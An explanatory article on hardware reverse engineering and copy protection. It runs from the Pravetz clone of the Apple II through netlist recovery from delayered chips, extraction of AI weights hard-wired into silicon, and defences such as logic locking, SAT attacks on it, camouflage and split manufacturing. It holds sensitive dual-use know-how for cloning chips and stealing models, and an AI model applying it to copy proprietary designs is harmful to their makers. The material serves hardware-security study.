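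Sgurev describes the Pravetz as fully compatible with the Apple II Plus but doesn't call it a copy. He was acting director from 1982 to 1987 of the institute that developed it, so he may not be neutral. The historian Victor Petrov calls it an Apple II clone in *Socialist Cyborgs* (2021). Marangozov never admitted to copying, but the journalist Nikola Krastev recalls a joke that the letters in IMKO stood for Marangozov copying the original. The machine's schematic and built-in software were essentially Apple's, with changes to the keyboard circuits for Cyrillic.

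Apple had published much of what a rival needed to copy its computer. Its 1978 reference manual included schematics and hardware maps. The 1979 edition also had ROM listings, which are printouts of the built-in software, according to the contents list in the Centre for Computing History's *Apple II* entry. It is unclear whether Marangozov's team used these manuals. The processor was a 6502, a standard part made by more than one company, and Bulgarian and Soviet factories produced substitutes for many of the other chips.

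The board was also slow enough that small differences in track length did not matter. The 6502 ran at 1 megahertz, so each clock cycle lasted 1,000 nanoseconds. The 15 extra millimetres of track that could cause errors in a modern memory link would have delayed a signal by a ten-thousandth of a cycle.

Bulgaria, too, built on foreign technology. The Computer History Museum's *Cold War Computing* (2025) describes a 1960s licence from Fujitsu under which hundreds of Bulgarian engineers trained in Japan. Petrov adds that Bulgaria either licensed most of its computer technology or reverse-engineered it from Western products that its intelligence services had obtained.

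Even so, missing parts held the project back. 3 Seas Europe's *How One Musician Created Bulgaria’s First Computer* reports that the first model had no floppy disk drive because Bulgaria couldn't make one, and that production peaked at 60,000 computers a year against a goal of 100,000. The same institute faced a similar problem with an industrial robot. A Bulgarian factory had bought the robot's mechanical parts, but the controller was under embargo, so the institute designed its own, which in the report's terms was a functional equivalent of one part inside a copy of the rest.

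### Defences on the board

Manufacturers can make a board harder to copy, but a leaked schematic undoes much of that work. Some grind the part numbers off their chips, for example, but the schematic may list them. Even without the schematic, an engineer can often identify a common chip from its package, its power pins and the parts around it.

Custom part numbers are harder for a rival to get around. If the supplier has only printed the maker's internal code on an ordinary chip, the rival can look for a standard part with the same pins and behaviour, but a chip that is itself custom, as in version C, has no standard equivalent.

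Designers can also hide connections on inner layers and join them with buried vias, plated holes that don't reach either surface. Visual inspection won't reveal these connections, but delayering can. The CM5 has buried vias between its second and ninth layers, but Schlaepfer still reconstructed the wiring. A rival with a correct netlist already knows what the hidden tracks connect.

Potting means covering the board in hard resin. Removing the resin can tear off parts and damage tracks, so the rival may ruin several devices. However, X-rays pass through ordinary resin. Potting also makes repairs difficult for the maker and can trap heat.

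Tamper sensors protect data more than wiring. Payment terminals often surround their sensitive chips with a mesh of fine wires, and if someone cuts it, a battery-powered circuit erases the encryption keys. The copper remains, so a rival can still delayer the board. A mesh might protect a doorbell camera's firmware or AI model, but few makers would accept the added cost, the need for a battery and the risk of erasing the keys by accident.

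### What the rival has for versions A, B and C

For version A, the rival can buy every chip and build a board that powers up and passes electrical tests. The board still needs firmware to do anything useful, and the original's model was never in the device. The rival could write its own firmware and connect the board to a different model, but the product would then be a functional equivalent rather than a replica, even if the board were an exact copy.

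The rival can also build a complete board for version B, but its storage chip will be blank, without the original's 0.5 GB model. If the rival owns an original device, it also has the model file, though the maker may have locked the file.

For version C, the rival has a board with an empty space for the accelerator. It can take accelerators from devices it has bought to test the board and build a few prototypes, but this makes no sense for mass production. It could instead redesign the board around an accelerator that is on sale, with a new power supply, different wiring and a model file compiled for the new chip. To manufacture exact clones, it would need its own supply of the custom chip, and for that it would first need the chip's internal circuit design.

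## Recovering a chip's design from the silicon

A rival can buy the standard chips in versions A and B, but for version C it has to design a replacement accelerator or recover the original's gate-level netlist from the silicon. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2019) states that recovery always succeeds with sufficient resources, so only the time and money required matter. The paper doesn't prove this, and the newest chips are much denser than those of 2019, but most of the known obstacles only add time and expense.

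### From a packaged chip to a netlist

Karadağ and colleagues divide the recovery of a netlist into five stages: sample preparation, imaging, stitching and stacking, segmentation, and netlist extraction.

Sample preparation begins with removing the package to expose the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit. Analysts often cut through all the layers of one die, destroying it, to learn how thick each layer is and what it is made of. They need this information to remove the layers of the next die with chemicals, polishing or ion beams. The surface has to stay flat, because if one side wears down faster, the image will show one layer's wires on one side and the next layer's wires on the other. A single scratch from dust can ruin a chip, according to Fyrbiak and colleagues.

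The wires in a modern chip are too small for a light microscope, so analysts use a scanning electron microscope, which moves a beam of electrons across the surface. Imaging can be slow. At one pixel for every 5 by 5 nanometres, a die of 100 square millimetres would need 4 trillion pixels per layer. At 10 million pixels per second, one microscope would take about 4.6 days per layer, or ten weeks for 15 layers.

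The microscope captures only a small area at a time, so each layer is imaged as thousands of overlapping tiles. Software stitches the tiles together by matching the overlaps, then stacks the layers so that the wires line up with the vias, the vertical connections between layers. If parallel wires are 90 nanometres apart and a tile is 90 nanometres out of place, each wire that crosses the seam will appear to connect to its neighbour.

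Segmentation means marking which pixels are wires, vias or parts of transistors. Digital chips repeat the same standard cells many times, so an analyst can work out what each kind of cell does once, then use software to search for matching cells. Researchers also train neural networks to segment the images. These networks need many labelled images, which some groups generate artificially from chip layouts. A network trained on one chip often does badly on another because shapes, materials and image brightness vary.

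In the last stage, software traces the wires and vias from cell to cell and records the connections. If it has identified only individual transistors, it must also work out which gates they form. For example, two transistors in series between the output and ground, together with two in parallel between the output and the power supply, make a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. The software recognises such groups by comparing small parts of the circuit with a library of known patterns.

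### Errors, spare chips and manual correction

An error at one stage carries over into the next. For example, uneven polishing can leave a patch of residue that looks bright under the microscope. The segmentation software may mistake it for metal and join two wires, creating a short circuit in the netlist.

The usual accuracy scores can hide such mistakes because they count pixels. A false bridge a few pixels wide hardly changes the score but connects two signals that should be separate. Karadağ and colleagues recommend counting only electrically significant differences, but few researchers have adopted this measure.

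Recovering a chip's design requires much higher accuracy than recovering a board's. NVDLA, an open accelerator with about 1.5 million cells, would have around 4.4 million connections if each cell had three. Software that got 99.99% of them right would still leave about 440 errors, scattered across a netlist too large for anyone to read through.

Nobody can restore a damaged layer, so a perfect result takes several copies of the chip. A second copy also helps where dust or residue has obscured part of the first, because the dirt is unlikely to be in the same place. Needing several copies is a modest obstacle for a rival who can buy more devices, but a serious one if the maker has built only a few.

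Karadağ and colleagues conclude that fully automatic recognition will remain unrealistic and that manual correction of the output is unavoidable in practice. They cite papers from 2018 to 2022 for this, so newer AI models may reduce the manual work by more than they expect.

### Turning gates into understood blocks

The recovered netlist is a list of gates without names, comments or boundaries between modules. A rival with a perfect netlist could copy the chip without understanding it, but would have to find out what the gates do to fix errors, change the design or reuse one part of it.

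Analysts first divide the netlist into groups. Gates in the same module tend to have more connections to each other than to the rest of the chip. Bits that belong to the same number tend to pass through similar logic and respond to the same control signals, so software can often identify the 32 memory elements that hold one 32-bit number.

The next task is to identify what each group does, usually by comparing it with known circuits. Suppose a group might be an adder for two 8-bit numbers. The lowest bit of either number can affect all nine output bits, because a carry can travel all the way up, while the highest bit can affect only the highest two. Counting the outputs each input affects puts the inputs in order. Software can then check the guess by looking for any input for which the unknown circuit and a real adder give different outputs. For 8-bit numbers it could try all 65,536 combinations,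 but for 32-bit numbers there are about 18 billion billion, so it uses a logical proof instead.

Control logic, which decides what the chip does next, is harder to isolate. Its next state depends on its current state, so analysts look for loops in the netlist. In real designs, the results of calculations also feed back into the control logic, so much of the chip can end up in one large loop.

Most published methods assume that the netlist has no errors, but the recovery process can't produce an error-free netlist. The analysis can expose some of these errors, though. If an accelerator contains 1,000 copies of the same multiplier and one has a different connection, that connection is probably a mistake. AI accelerators may be easier to check than most chips because they repeat the same arithmetic units so often.

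The final step, working out what the whole algorithm is for, still depends on experts. In *I see an IC* (Walendy, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 41 volunteers at a university solved small circuit puzzles while a camera tracked their eyes. They had to work out which settings of three switches would light the bulbs without setting off a warning sign. The recordings showed accurately which gates people were looking at, so eye tracking is a useful research method. But a rival couldn't use results from such small puzzles to estimate how long a team would need for a million gates.

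### Published research and private laboratories

Karadağ and colleagues reviewed 187 peer-reviewed papers: 87 on recovering netlists from chips, 77 on analysing netlists and 23 on programmable chips. Most of the chip papers that state a process node cover nodes between 180 and 28 nanometres, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers cover FinFETs, transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel that came into use around 2012 at 22 nanometres and below. None covers gate-all-around transistors, the newest type, which reached production around 2022. Another 39 papers don't state the node.

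A rival could draw on published work if the maker of version C chose 28 nanometres to save money, but would have very little public research to follow if the maker chose 5 nanometres.

The published tools are also hard to reuse. Only 30 sets of software, images or other materials accompany the 187 papers, and Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results for just seven. Of the other 23, five were no longer accessible, some had no results to test, and most of the failed attempts lacked the original data or scoring software, so the low count doesn't mean the published results were wrong. All 20 of the available tools ran, though 14 needed fixes first. A rival could build on this work but couldn't download a complete system that turns a chip into a netlist.

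TechInsights, a commercial laboratory, offers full circuit extraction, which it says can take several months. It also offers to identify FinFET and gate-all-around transistors, but this only requires examining a few transistors in cross-section, so it doesn't show that the company can trace a whole circuit built from them. Its brochure gives no error rates, prices or maximum circuit size. Many of its customers want evidence for patent disputes, which may require analysing only one small part of a chip.

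Private capability is probably ahead of the published research. The equipment can cost millions of dollars, and its main users, who work in national security and supply-chain checks, have little reason to publish. Export controls and intellectual property law discourage others from publishing. Materials were released for 10% of papers with defence funding or affiliations and 7% of those with industry affiliations, compared with 19% of the rest. The published record therefore shows the minimum that someone can do, and it is not known how much further the best laboratories have got.

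### Why the netlist is not ready for another factory

A factory can't make a chip from a gate-level netlist alone, even a perfect one. The netlist lists gates from the original factory's cell library, and other factories have different cells. A rival using another factory has to replace each cell with an equivalent and then repeat the physical design. The rival also needs new memory blocks, which depend on the factory, and has to redesign analog circuits such as clock generators, which depend on the exact behaviour of the transistors.

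A copied chip can fail on timing even if the rival has an equivalent for every gate. At 1 gigahertz, a signal has 1,000 picoseconds to get from one memory element to the next. If it passes through 20 gates that take 40 picoseconds each, it arrives after 800 picoseconds. If the rival's gates take 60 picoseconds each, it arrives after 1,200, which is too late. The rival would have to slow the chip to about 830 megahertz or redesign that part of the logic.

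Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, took an AI chip design from code to a 5-nanometre layout that met its timing requirements at 1 gigahertz. The layout also passed standard checks that it followed the factory's rules on shapes and spacing and that it matched the netlist. If a rival's recovered netlist contains a false connection, a layout with the same false connection will still pass the netlist check.

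Copying the original layout instead of the netlist wouldn't avoid this work, since a layout fits only one process and is hard to interpret without that process's documentation. In *Reverse engineering an ASIC*, van Driel and Post solve a puzzle that starts from a chip's layout file. The file consists of shapes on numbered layers, and it's impossible to tell from the numbers alone which layers are metal and which are silicon. They identified the process from the cell names as SkyWater's 130-nanometre one, whose documentation is public. A rival with only photographs would have no cell names, and the documentation for advanced processes is normally confidential.

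### Programmable chips

A maker that sells few devices may avoid the cost of a custom chip by using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). This is a standard chip whose logic and wiring the customer sets with a configuration file called a bitstream. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so they load the bitstream each time they start, usually from a separate memory chip on the board.

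If version C used an FPGA, the rival could buy the same model and would need only the bitstream, which it could read from the memory chip or record on its way to the FPGA. An unencrypted bitstream should work in another FPGA of the same model, so the rival could clone the accelerator without working out its gate-level design. Many FPGAs support encrypted bitstreams, but researchers have got past the encryption on several product lines by measuring power use or electromagnetic emissions, reading out keys optically, or exploiting bugs in the security features.

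Understanding or changing the design is harder because manufacturers don't usually publish what each bit in the bitstream does. An FPGA builds its logic from small lookup tables. A two-input table stores four output bits, one for each input combination, so 0001 makes an AND gate and 0111 makes an OR gate. Researchers create a design with one known gate, change only that gate, and compare the two bitstreams to find which bits differ. They repeat this for other parts of the chip and for the switches that connect its wires.

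Several groups report 100% accuracy with this approach, but some tested it on circuits as small as a 3-bit adder. Most of the work concerns AMD chips, and much of it relies on design software that AMD discontinued in 2013. Karadağ and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed public tool that can recover the netlist from any given bitstream. The most useful public tools come from open-source projects such as Project X-Ray and IceStorm, which cover particular chip families and are incomplete. A rival who works from a bitstream still avoids the polishing, the microscope and most of the image errors.

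### Stored data can be easier to recover than circuits

An attacker who wants the data stored in a chip may need much less than a netlist. Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*, developed a severity score for attacks that involve hardware reverse engineering. They interviewed 21 experts, including themselves, and asked them among other things how critical an attack is if it requires a given result. Attacks that need only an early result generally got higher ratings:

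| Result the attacker needs | Average rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Photograph of the bare die | 0.90 |
| Microscope images, not yet stitched | 0.62 |
| Stitched layers | 0.51 |
| Aligned stack of layers | 0.42 |
| Gate-level netlist | 0.34 |
| Understanding of part of the design | 0.11 |
| Understanding of the whole design | 0.07 |

The score combines exploitability (E), which includes this rating, with impact (I):

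Score = 10 × [0.65 × S(E) × R + 0.84 × 1.111 × I] / 1.49

S is an S-shaped curve that makes the score more sensitive to changes in exploitability. R is 0.63 if a countermeasure exists and 1 if none does. Impact covers five kinds of harm, each with its own weight. Theft of a design causes only one, loss of confidentiality, which has a weight of 0.48 out of a total of 2.99. The highest rating for any harm is 0.9, so the impact is 1 − (1 − 0.9)^(0.48/2.99), or about 0.31.

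Stealing the design of a proprietary multiplier scores 2.17 out of 10, while reading secret keys from a chip's unprotected memory scores 7.36. Reading the keys requires only unstitched images and ordinary laboratory equipment, and it gives the attacker control of the device. Both attacks score as medium under CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities, at 4.9 and 6.4 respectively.

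Makers still have reason to take design theft seriously despite its low score. The experts gave that kind of harm the lowest weight, and Hepp and colleagues acknowledge that the designer's losses could be significant. The score also doesn't estimate how often such thefts happen.

### Chips with the model in their wiring

In most AI devices, the weights are in a memory chip, so photographs of the accelerator don't reveal them. Some newer chips have the weights built in. One is HC1, which the founder of the start-up Taalas announced in *The path to ubiquitous AI* (Bajic). AMD bought Taalas in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). HC1 contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and generates about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user. Taalas needs two months to turn a new model into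 a chip.

Bajic told The Next Platform (2026) that a single transistor stores four bits and does the related multiplication, but he wouldn't explain how. He calls the hard-wired part a mask ROM, a memory whose contents are fixed by the pattern the factory prints on the chip. The contents are physical shapes, so someone with a microscope can often read them. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues hardware weaknesses, notes that secrets are easier to extract from mask ROM than from memory that the maker programs once after manufacture.

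Liu and colleagues' chip design, which nobody has built, stores weights in its wiring. Each 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so each artificial neuron has 16 regions, one for each value. A wire takes each input to the region for its weight. If three inputs have weights of 3, 5 and 3, the first and third go to the "3" region and the second goes to the "5" region. The circuit adds up the inputs in each region before multiplying, which gives 3 × (x₁ + x₃) + 5 × x₂. Anyone who can see which region each wire ends in can read off the weights.

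In this design, the wires that encode the weights are in metal layers 8 to 11, near the top of the chip, and everything below is the same in all 16 chips in the system. An attacker would reach the weight layers first, and their wires are coarser than those near the transistors, so they should be easier to photograph. An attacker who knew how the regions were arranged might be able to recover the model from these four layers, without a full netlist.

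HC1 would probably be harder to read. According to Zuhair's *This New AI Chipmaker, Taalas, Hard-Wires AI Models Into Silicon*, it has an area of 815 square millimetres and uses a 6-nanometre process. That leaves at most about 0.1 square micrometres per weight, so the attacker would need an electron microscope. At the imaging speed assumed above, each layer would take about 38 days. At the same density, the 1-billion-weight model in version C would take up about an eighth of the area, so each layer would take less than five days.

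The attacker would then need to decode the images. Some chips scramble the order of the bits in a ROM, but an analyst can usually work out the order from the circuits around the memory, according to the security company IOActive (2024). Encryption is a much greater obstacle, but it may not suit a chip like HC1, because a transistor that multiplies by a stored weight presumably needs the unencrypted weight. XPU.pub's analysis mentions codebooks, which in AI chips are usually tables that translate short codes into weights. If HC1 uses them this way, the attacker would need the codebooks as well as the ROM.

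A few misread weights would probably do less harm than a few wrong connections in a netlist, because a language model's output depends on many weights. But a systematic mistake, such as reading every row in the wrong order, would make the copy useless.

Nobody needs to photograph HC1 to get its model, because Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. A copy recovered from the chip would be worse than the published model, since Taalas reduced the weights to 3 and 6 bits, which lowered the quality somewhat. The risk would be greater for a company that put a secret model into such a chip. The company could keep part of the model out of the wiring by using low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. HC1 holds these in on-chip memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so images of the dismantled chip would show only the base model.

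## Chip designs made to resist copying

A rival who photographs every layer of a chip can usually recover its gates and wires, so some makers design chips that are hard to copy even then. Researchers have developed four main defences, which work against different attackers. Hepp and colleagues sort attackers by position into groups such as end customers, the foundry (the factory that makes the chips) and the companies that help design them. A customer has only the finished chip, while the foundry has the layout.

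| Defence | What it hides | From a buyer? | From the foundry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged gates | What some of the gates do | Yes | No, because the foundry has to make them |
| Logic locking | A key without which the circuit gives wrong outputs | Yes, unless the buyer can read it from the chip | Yes |
| Split manufacturing | The upper layers of wiring | No | Yes, from the foundry that makes the lower layers |
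| Activation by device identity | Nothing about the design, but each chip needs its own unlocking code | No | No, but extra chips stay locked |

None of these keeps the design from an insider at the maker who can open the original files.

### Camouflaged gates

An analyst can normally tell a NAND gate from a NOR gate by its shape. Camouflaged gates look alike under a microscope but do different things. Some contain dummy contacts, which seem to connect two layers but don't. Others rely on doping, which adds impurities that determine when a transistor switches on. The right doping keeps a transistor on or off whatever its input. If one input of a NAND gate leads only to such transistors, the gate only inverts the other input, but it still looks like a NAND gate.

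*REVERSIM* (2023), which presents software for studying how people reverse-engineer circuits, describes two kinds of disguised gates. Camouflaged gates look like each other but unlike ordinary gates, so an analyst at least knows which gates are uncertain. Covert gates look like ordinary ones. The paper cites patents as a sign that companies use both kinds in real products.

Camouflage can slow a circuit and increase its power use. In *Threshold-Dependent Camouflaged Cells to Secure Circuits Against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (2016), using doping to hide up to 40% of the gates in a benchmark circuit increased delay by about 70% and power use by about 30%. Designers therefore prefer to hide a small number of gates. Even 63 gates with three possible functions each allow 3⁶³, or about 10³⁰, different circuits, which is far too many to try one by one.

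An attacker can work out the hidden gates without trying every possible circuit. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Design-for-Trust Techniques* lists every method of choosing which gates to camouflage, including the university's own, as vulnerable to an attack called DeCamo, which compares the outputs of a working chip with those of the possible circuits. On large benchmark circuits with 56 to 128 hidden gates, DeCamo took less than 42 minutes. It works the same way as the best-known attack on logic locking.

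### Logic locking

A chip designer that uses logic locking adds gates controlled by a secret key, sends the locked layout to the foundry, and stores the key in protected memory on each finished chip. If the foundry makes extra chips to sell, it has no key to put in them.

For example, suppose a circuit has three inputs and its output is (a AND b) OR c. The designer puts an XOR gate on the wire between the AND and the OR, and connects the gate's other input to a key bit, k. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so it passes the signal unchanged if k is 0, which is the correct key, and inverts it if k is 1.

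| a | b | c | Output with k = 0 (correct) | Output with k = 1 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The wrong key corrupts four of the eight outputs. In a university lecture, Pearce (2026) describes corrupting half the outputs as ideal. If a wrong key changed nothing, the lock would be useless, and if it changed every output, an attacker could recover the correct outputs by inverting them all.

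If the correct key bit for every XOR gate were 0, an attacker could read the key from the netlist. Designers therefore add XNOR gates, which pass the signal unchanged when the key bit is 1, and let the synthesis software merge the key gates into the surrounding logic.

### The satisfiability attack

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, showed that an attacker with the locked netlist and a working chip doesn't need to try every possible value to find the key, which would be infeasible for a 128-bit key.

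Suppose the designer also puts an XOR gate with a second key bit on input c. There are now four possible keys, and the correct one is 00. The attacker looks for an input for which two keys give different outputs. Keys 00 and 01 do so when a, b and c are 001, so the attacker tries that input on the working chip. The chip outputs 1, which eliminates 01. The three remaining keys don't all give the same output for 000, so the attacker tries that next. The chip outputs 0, which eliminates 10 and 11 and leaves only 00.

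| Key | Output for input 001 | Output for input 000 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Working chip | 1 | 0 |

For larger circuits, the attacker finds these inputs with a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022) describes an attack that uses two copies of the locked circuit with the same inputs but separate keys. The solver looks for an input and two keys that make the copies' outputs differ. The attacker tests each such input on the real chip and adds the result as a condition that both keys must satisfy.

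If two keys give different outputs for the same input, at most one of them can match the chip, so every test eliminates at least one key. No test eliminates the correct key. When the solver finds no more disagreements, all the remaining keys give the same outputs for every possible input. The correct key is one of them, so any of them will unlock the circuit.

The attack therefore always succeeds eventually, and a designer can only delay it by increasing the number of tests it needs or the time the solver takes for each one. For this reason, *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends judging a lock by those two quantities instead of by key length alone.

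Subramanyan and colleagues tried the attack on 441 circuits locked with six published methods and unlocked 418 of them, or 95%. Subramanyan adds in the blog post *HOST 2015 Paper and Code Online* that it worked even when the lock was allowed to take up 50% more area.

Thornton (2026), in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, counted exactly how many keys remained possible after each test. He locked an 8-bit adder with a 24-bit key, which has about 16.8 million possible values. When he placed the key gates to interfere with each other as much as possible, a method promoted as "strong" locking, 131,072 keys remained after the first test, 12,288 after the second and 48 after the third. After eight tests, only the correct key remained, even though Thornton chose the inputs at random. When he placed the key gates randomly, 8,192 keys passed every test, but they all worked equally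 well, so 13 of the 24 key bits added no protection.

These experiments assume more access than a rival may have. The attacker has to set and read the chip's memory elements, usually through the scan chains that factories use for testing. If the maker disables these after testing, the attacker has to work through the ordinary pins, which takes much longer. Multipliers are also hard for solvers, and an AI accelerator contains many of them. But locking the multipliers wouldn't help the maker much, because a rival who recognises one can substitute its own design.

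### Locks built to survive the attack

Designers responded with locks such as SARLock and Anti-SAT, in which each wrong key gives a wrong output for very few inputs, ideally just one. Each test then eliminates only one key. When Thornton used such a lock on the adder, 300 tests eliminated 300 keys and left 16,776,916. At a billion tests per second, eliminating every wrong 64-bit key would take about 585 years.

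By the same calculation, a chip locked this way with a wrong 64-bit key would make one mistake about every 585 years if it processed a billion random inputs per second, so a pirate could sell it as it is. Designers therefore combine such a lock with ordinary key gates, which corrupt many outputs when the key is wrong. AppSAT, a version of the satisfiability attack, gets around the combination by stopping once it has a key with a low enough error rate. Shen and Zhou (2017) defeated SARLock combinations with Double DIP, which looks for tests that eliminate at least two wrong keys at once and so solves the ordinary lock first.

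TTLock also changes the original circuit so that it flips an output for one secret input pattern. A separate unit flips the output back if the key matches that pattern. If an attacker removes this unit, the remaining circuit still contains the error. However, *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) notes that locks that cause errors for only a few inputs leave recognisable structures in the netlist. Programs such as KRATT search for these structures.

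Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek (2026), in *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography*, measured the cost and strength of four older locks on four benchmark circuits, with 128 key bits each. They also tested their own design, SOHNI:

| Lock | Extra area | Time to break |
|---|---|---|
| XOR and XNOR gates | −1% to 3% | 19 seconds to 55 minutes |
| Lookup tables | 1% to 12% | 23 seconds to 84 minutes |
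| Anti-SAT | 1% to 5% | 23 seconds to 7 minutes |
| TTLock | 1% to 7% | 2.5 minutes to 6 hours |
| SOHNI, smallest version | 2% to 106% | Not broken in three days |

(One locked circuit came out slightly smaller than the original, presumably because the synthesis software happened to optimise it better.)

SOHNI combines TTLock with a small cipher. The cipher turns the real key into TTLock's secret pattern, so an attacker who finds the pattern still can't calculate the key. Lookup tables hide the boundary between the cipher and the rest of the circuit. An older lock based on the AES cipher lacked this protection. It made one benchmark circuit 24 times larger, yet Aksoy and colleagues cut the cipher out in 3.4 hours.

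SOHNI's cipher has a fixed size, so it would add very little to a chip as large as an AI accelerator. The longest signal path in the test circuits became 51% to 73% longer, but the actual loss of speed could be much smaller. Much of that path probably runs through the cipher, whose output stays constant once the key is loaded.

Only SOHNI's designers are known to have attacked it, and they did so for only three days. They accept that an attacker might find the altered circuit and guess the secret pattern. A foundry that wanted to sell unmodified extra chips would still need the key. But a rival making its own version could presumably correct the one flipped output and leave out the cipher.

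SCONE, a logic lock published in 2025, shows why outsiders need to repeat such tests. It adds extra inputs to a circuit, each of which is the XOR of some of the original inputs. With n original inputs and m extra ones, an attacker was supposed to face 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ combinations instead of 2ⁿ. *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (Saha, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) proved that only 2ⁿ can occur, because the original inputs determine the extra ones. For example, if the original inputs are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the extra ones are x₁ XOR x₂ and x₂ XOR x₃, there are only 8 possible combinations, not 32.

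When the chip itself calculates the extra inputs, an attacker can also work out the formulas from the netlist. Saha and colleagues succeeded in every test, including one on an Arm Cortex-M0 processor, where they recovered 400 extra inputs in less than four minutes. This removes the claimed extra protection but doesn't by itself reveal the key. They suggest adding an AND operation to each formula. The repaired version resisted every attack they tried, but they don't claim to have proved it secure.

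Outsiders often can't test these locks easily because, according to *LockForge* (2025), most have no published reference code. *LockForge* uses language models to write the code from the papers describing the locks, which could allow independent testing sooner after publication. Some designers are working on dynamic locks, which use a cipher's changing output instead of a fixed key. As of late 2026, no inexpensive lock has withstood years of outside attack.

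### Camouflage that imitates another circuit

After recovering a netlist, an analyst can use a graph neural network, a model that works on networks of connected points, to guess what each part does from its wiring. Designers can try to mislead such models with a newer kind of camouflage that makes a whole block look like a different one.

In March 2026, Fan, Koblah and Forte (2026), in *Disguising Topology and Side-Channel Information through Covert Gate- and ML-Enabled IP Camouflaging*, tested two ways of doing this. Graph Matching fits the real circuit onto the wiring of a decoy, layer by layer, and uses covert gates to disable whatever the real circuit doesn't need. IP Camouflage uses a neural network to generate a blend of the two circuits, then corrects its errors with covert gates. The group disguised S-boxes, the substitution tables inside ciphers, as those of other ciphers. The F1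 scores show how strongly the classifier associated the result with the real circuit and with the decoy:

| Disguise | Method | F1 for real circuit | F1 for decoy | Rank of correct key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRESENT as DES | IP Camouflage | 0.10 | 0.37 | 34 of 64 |
| PRESENT as DES | Graph Matching | 0.05 | 0.32 | 34 of 64 |
| PRESENT as AES | IP Camouflage | 0.05 | 0.95 | 115 of 256 |
| PRESENT as AES | Graph Matching | 0.10 | 0.84 | 120 of 256 |
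| DES as AES | IP Camouflage | 0.005 | 0.90 | 136 of 256 |
| DES as AES | Graph Matching | 0.015 | 0.89 | 125 of 256 |

The last column comes from a simulated attempt to find the cipher's key from the chip's power use. The attacker has to predict how power use depends on the key, and this prediction differs for each cipher. An attacker who believed the disguise ranked the correct key near the middle of the list, no better than guessing. But the experiment used only three ciphers, so a suspicious attacker could try the prediction for each.

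The disguised circuits took up 2% to 14% more area and used 2% to 25% more power than the decoys. The increases would be much larger relative to the unprotected originals, since an AES S-box handles 8 bits at a time and a PRESENT S-box only 4.

An accelerator would need larger disguises. In *Scalable IP Mimicry*, Fan, Rushevich and colleagues (2025) disguised a multiplier with 45,740 nodes as a circuit for calculating logarithms. With Graph Matching, the classifier's F1 score was 0.33 for the real function and 0.63 for the decoy. With a third method, which builds everything from NAND gates, the scores were 0.22 and 0.51. This method added less area, but its logic was only 93.2% accurate, which is hardly acceptable in a multiplier. Satisfiability attacks did not succeed within 24 hours on any circuit except the smallest, which had 13 nodes.

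These results depend on covert gates staying hidden. According to the 2025 paper, nobody has reverse-engineered them in the published literature, but Domenic Forte, who co-wrote the paper, helped to invent them, and few people may have tried. A human analyst could also recognize the disguise, since an AI accelerator with thousands of logarithm circuits and no multipliers would look odd.

### Split manufacturing

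In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and the lower layers of wiring, and a second factory the maker trusts adds the upper layers. The first foundry sees loose ends where wires should continue upwards. If 100 loose outputs each connect to a different one of 100 loose inputs, there are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to join them.

The foundry can guess the connections much better than chance because layout software places connected gates close together to keep the wires short, so the nearest suitable input is often the right one. The foundry can also rule out connections that would create a loop or overload a gate. A designer can counter this by moving connected gates apart, but the longer wires slow the chip and increase its power use. The two factories also have to align their layers precisely, and the extra handling raises costs and produces more faulty chips.

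Split manufacturing doesn't stop a rival who buys the device and photographs the chip, because a finished chip contains all its layers. Even the first foundry can buy one once it is on sale. The method is better suited to chips that outsiders can't easily get, such as those in military equipment or a company's own data centres. It might also keep a model built into a chip's wiring secret from the first foundry, if a second foundry could add the upper layers that hold the weights in Liu and colleagues' design.

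### Device identities and activation

A physical unclonable function (PUF) gives a chip an identity based on random variations in manufacturing. One common kind uses ordinary memory cells. Each cell has two halves that are identical in the layout, but tiny random differences in the finished transistors make one half slightly stronger. When the power comes on, the stronger half determines whether the cell starts as 0 or 1. A rival who copies the layout perfectly still gets different random variations, and therefore a different identity.

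A chip's identity can vary slightly between readings because heat and electrical noise can change the result in evenly matched cells. If a chip uses 256 cells, two readings might differ in about 13 of them, while two different chips would differ in about 128. A check that tolerates up to 50 differences would recognise the right chip and almost never accept another. An encryption key has to be exactly the same every time, so producing one also requires error-correction circuits. These take up area on the chip, and the maker has to register every chip individually.

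Aksoy and colleagues mention a proposal to use such identities to activate chips. In a typical scheme, a new chip is locked and reports its identity to the maker. The maker signs this identity with a private key that it keeps on its own computers, and the chip unlocks only if the signature is valid and matches its own cells. If the foundry makes 10,000 chips and reports 8,000, the other 2,000 stay locked, and a code from an activated chip won't work on them, whereas with ordinary logic locking one stolen key could unlock them all.

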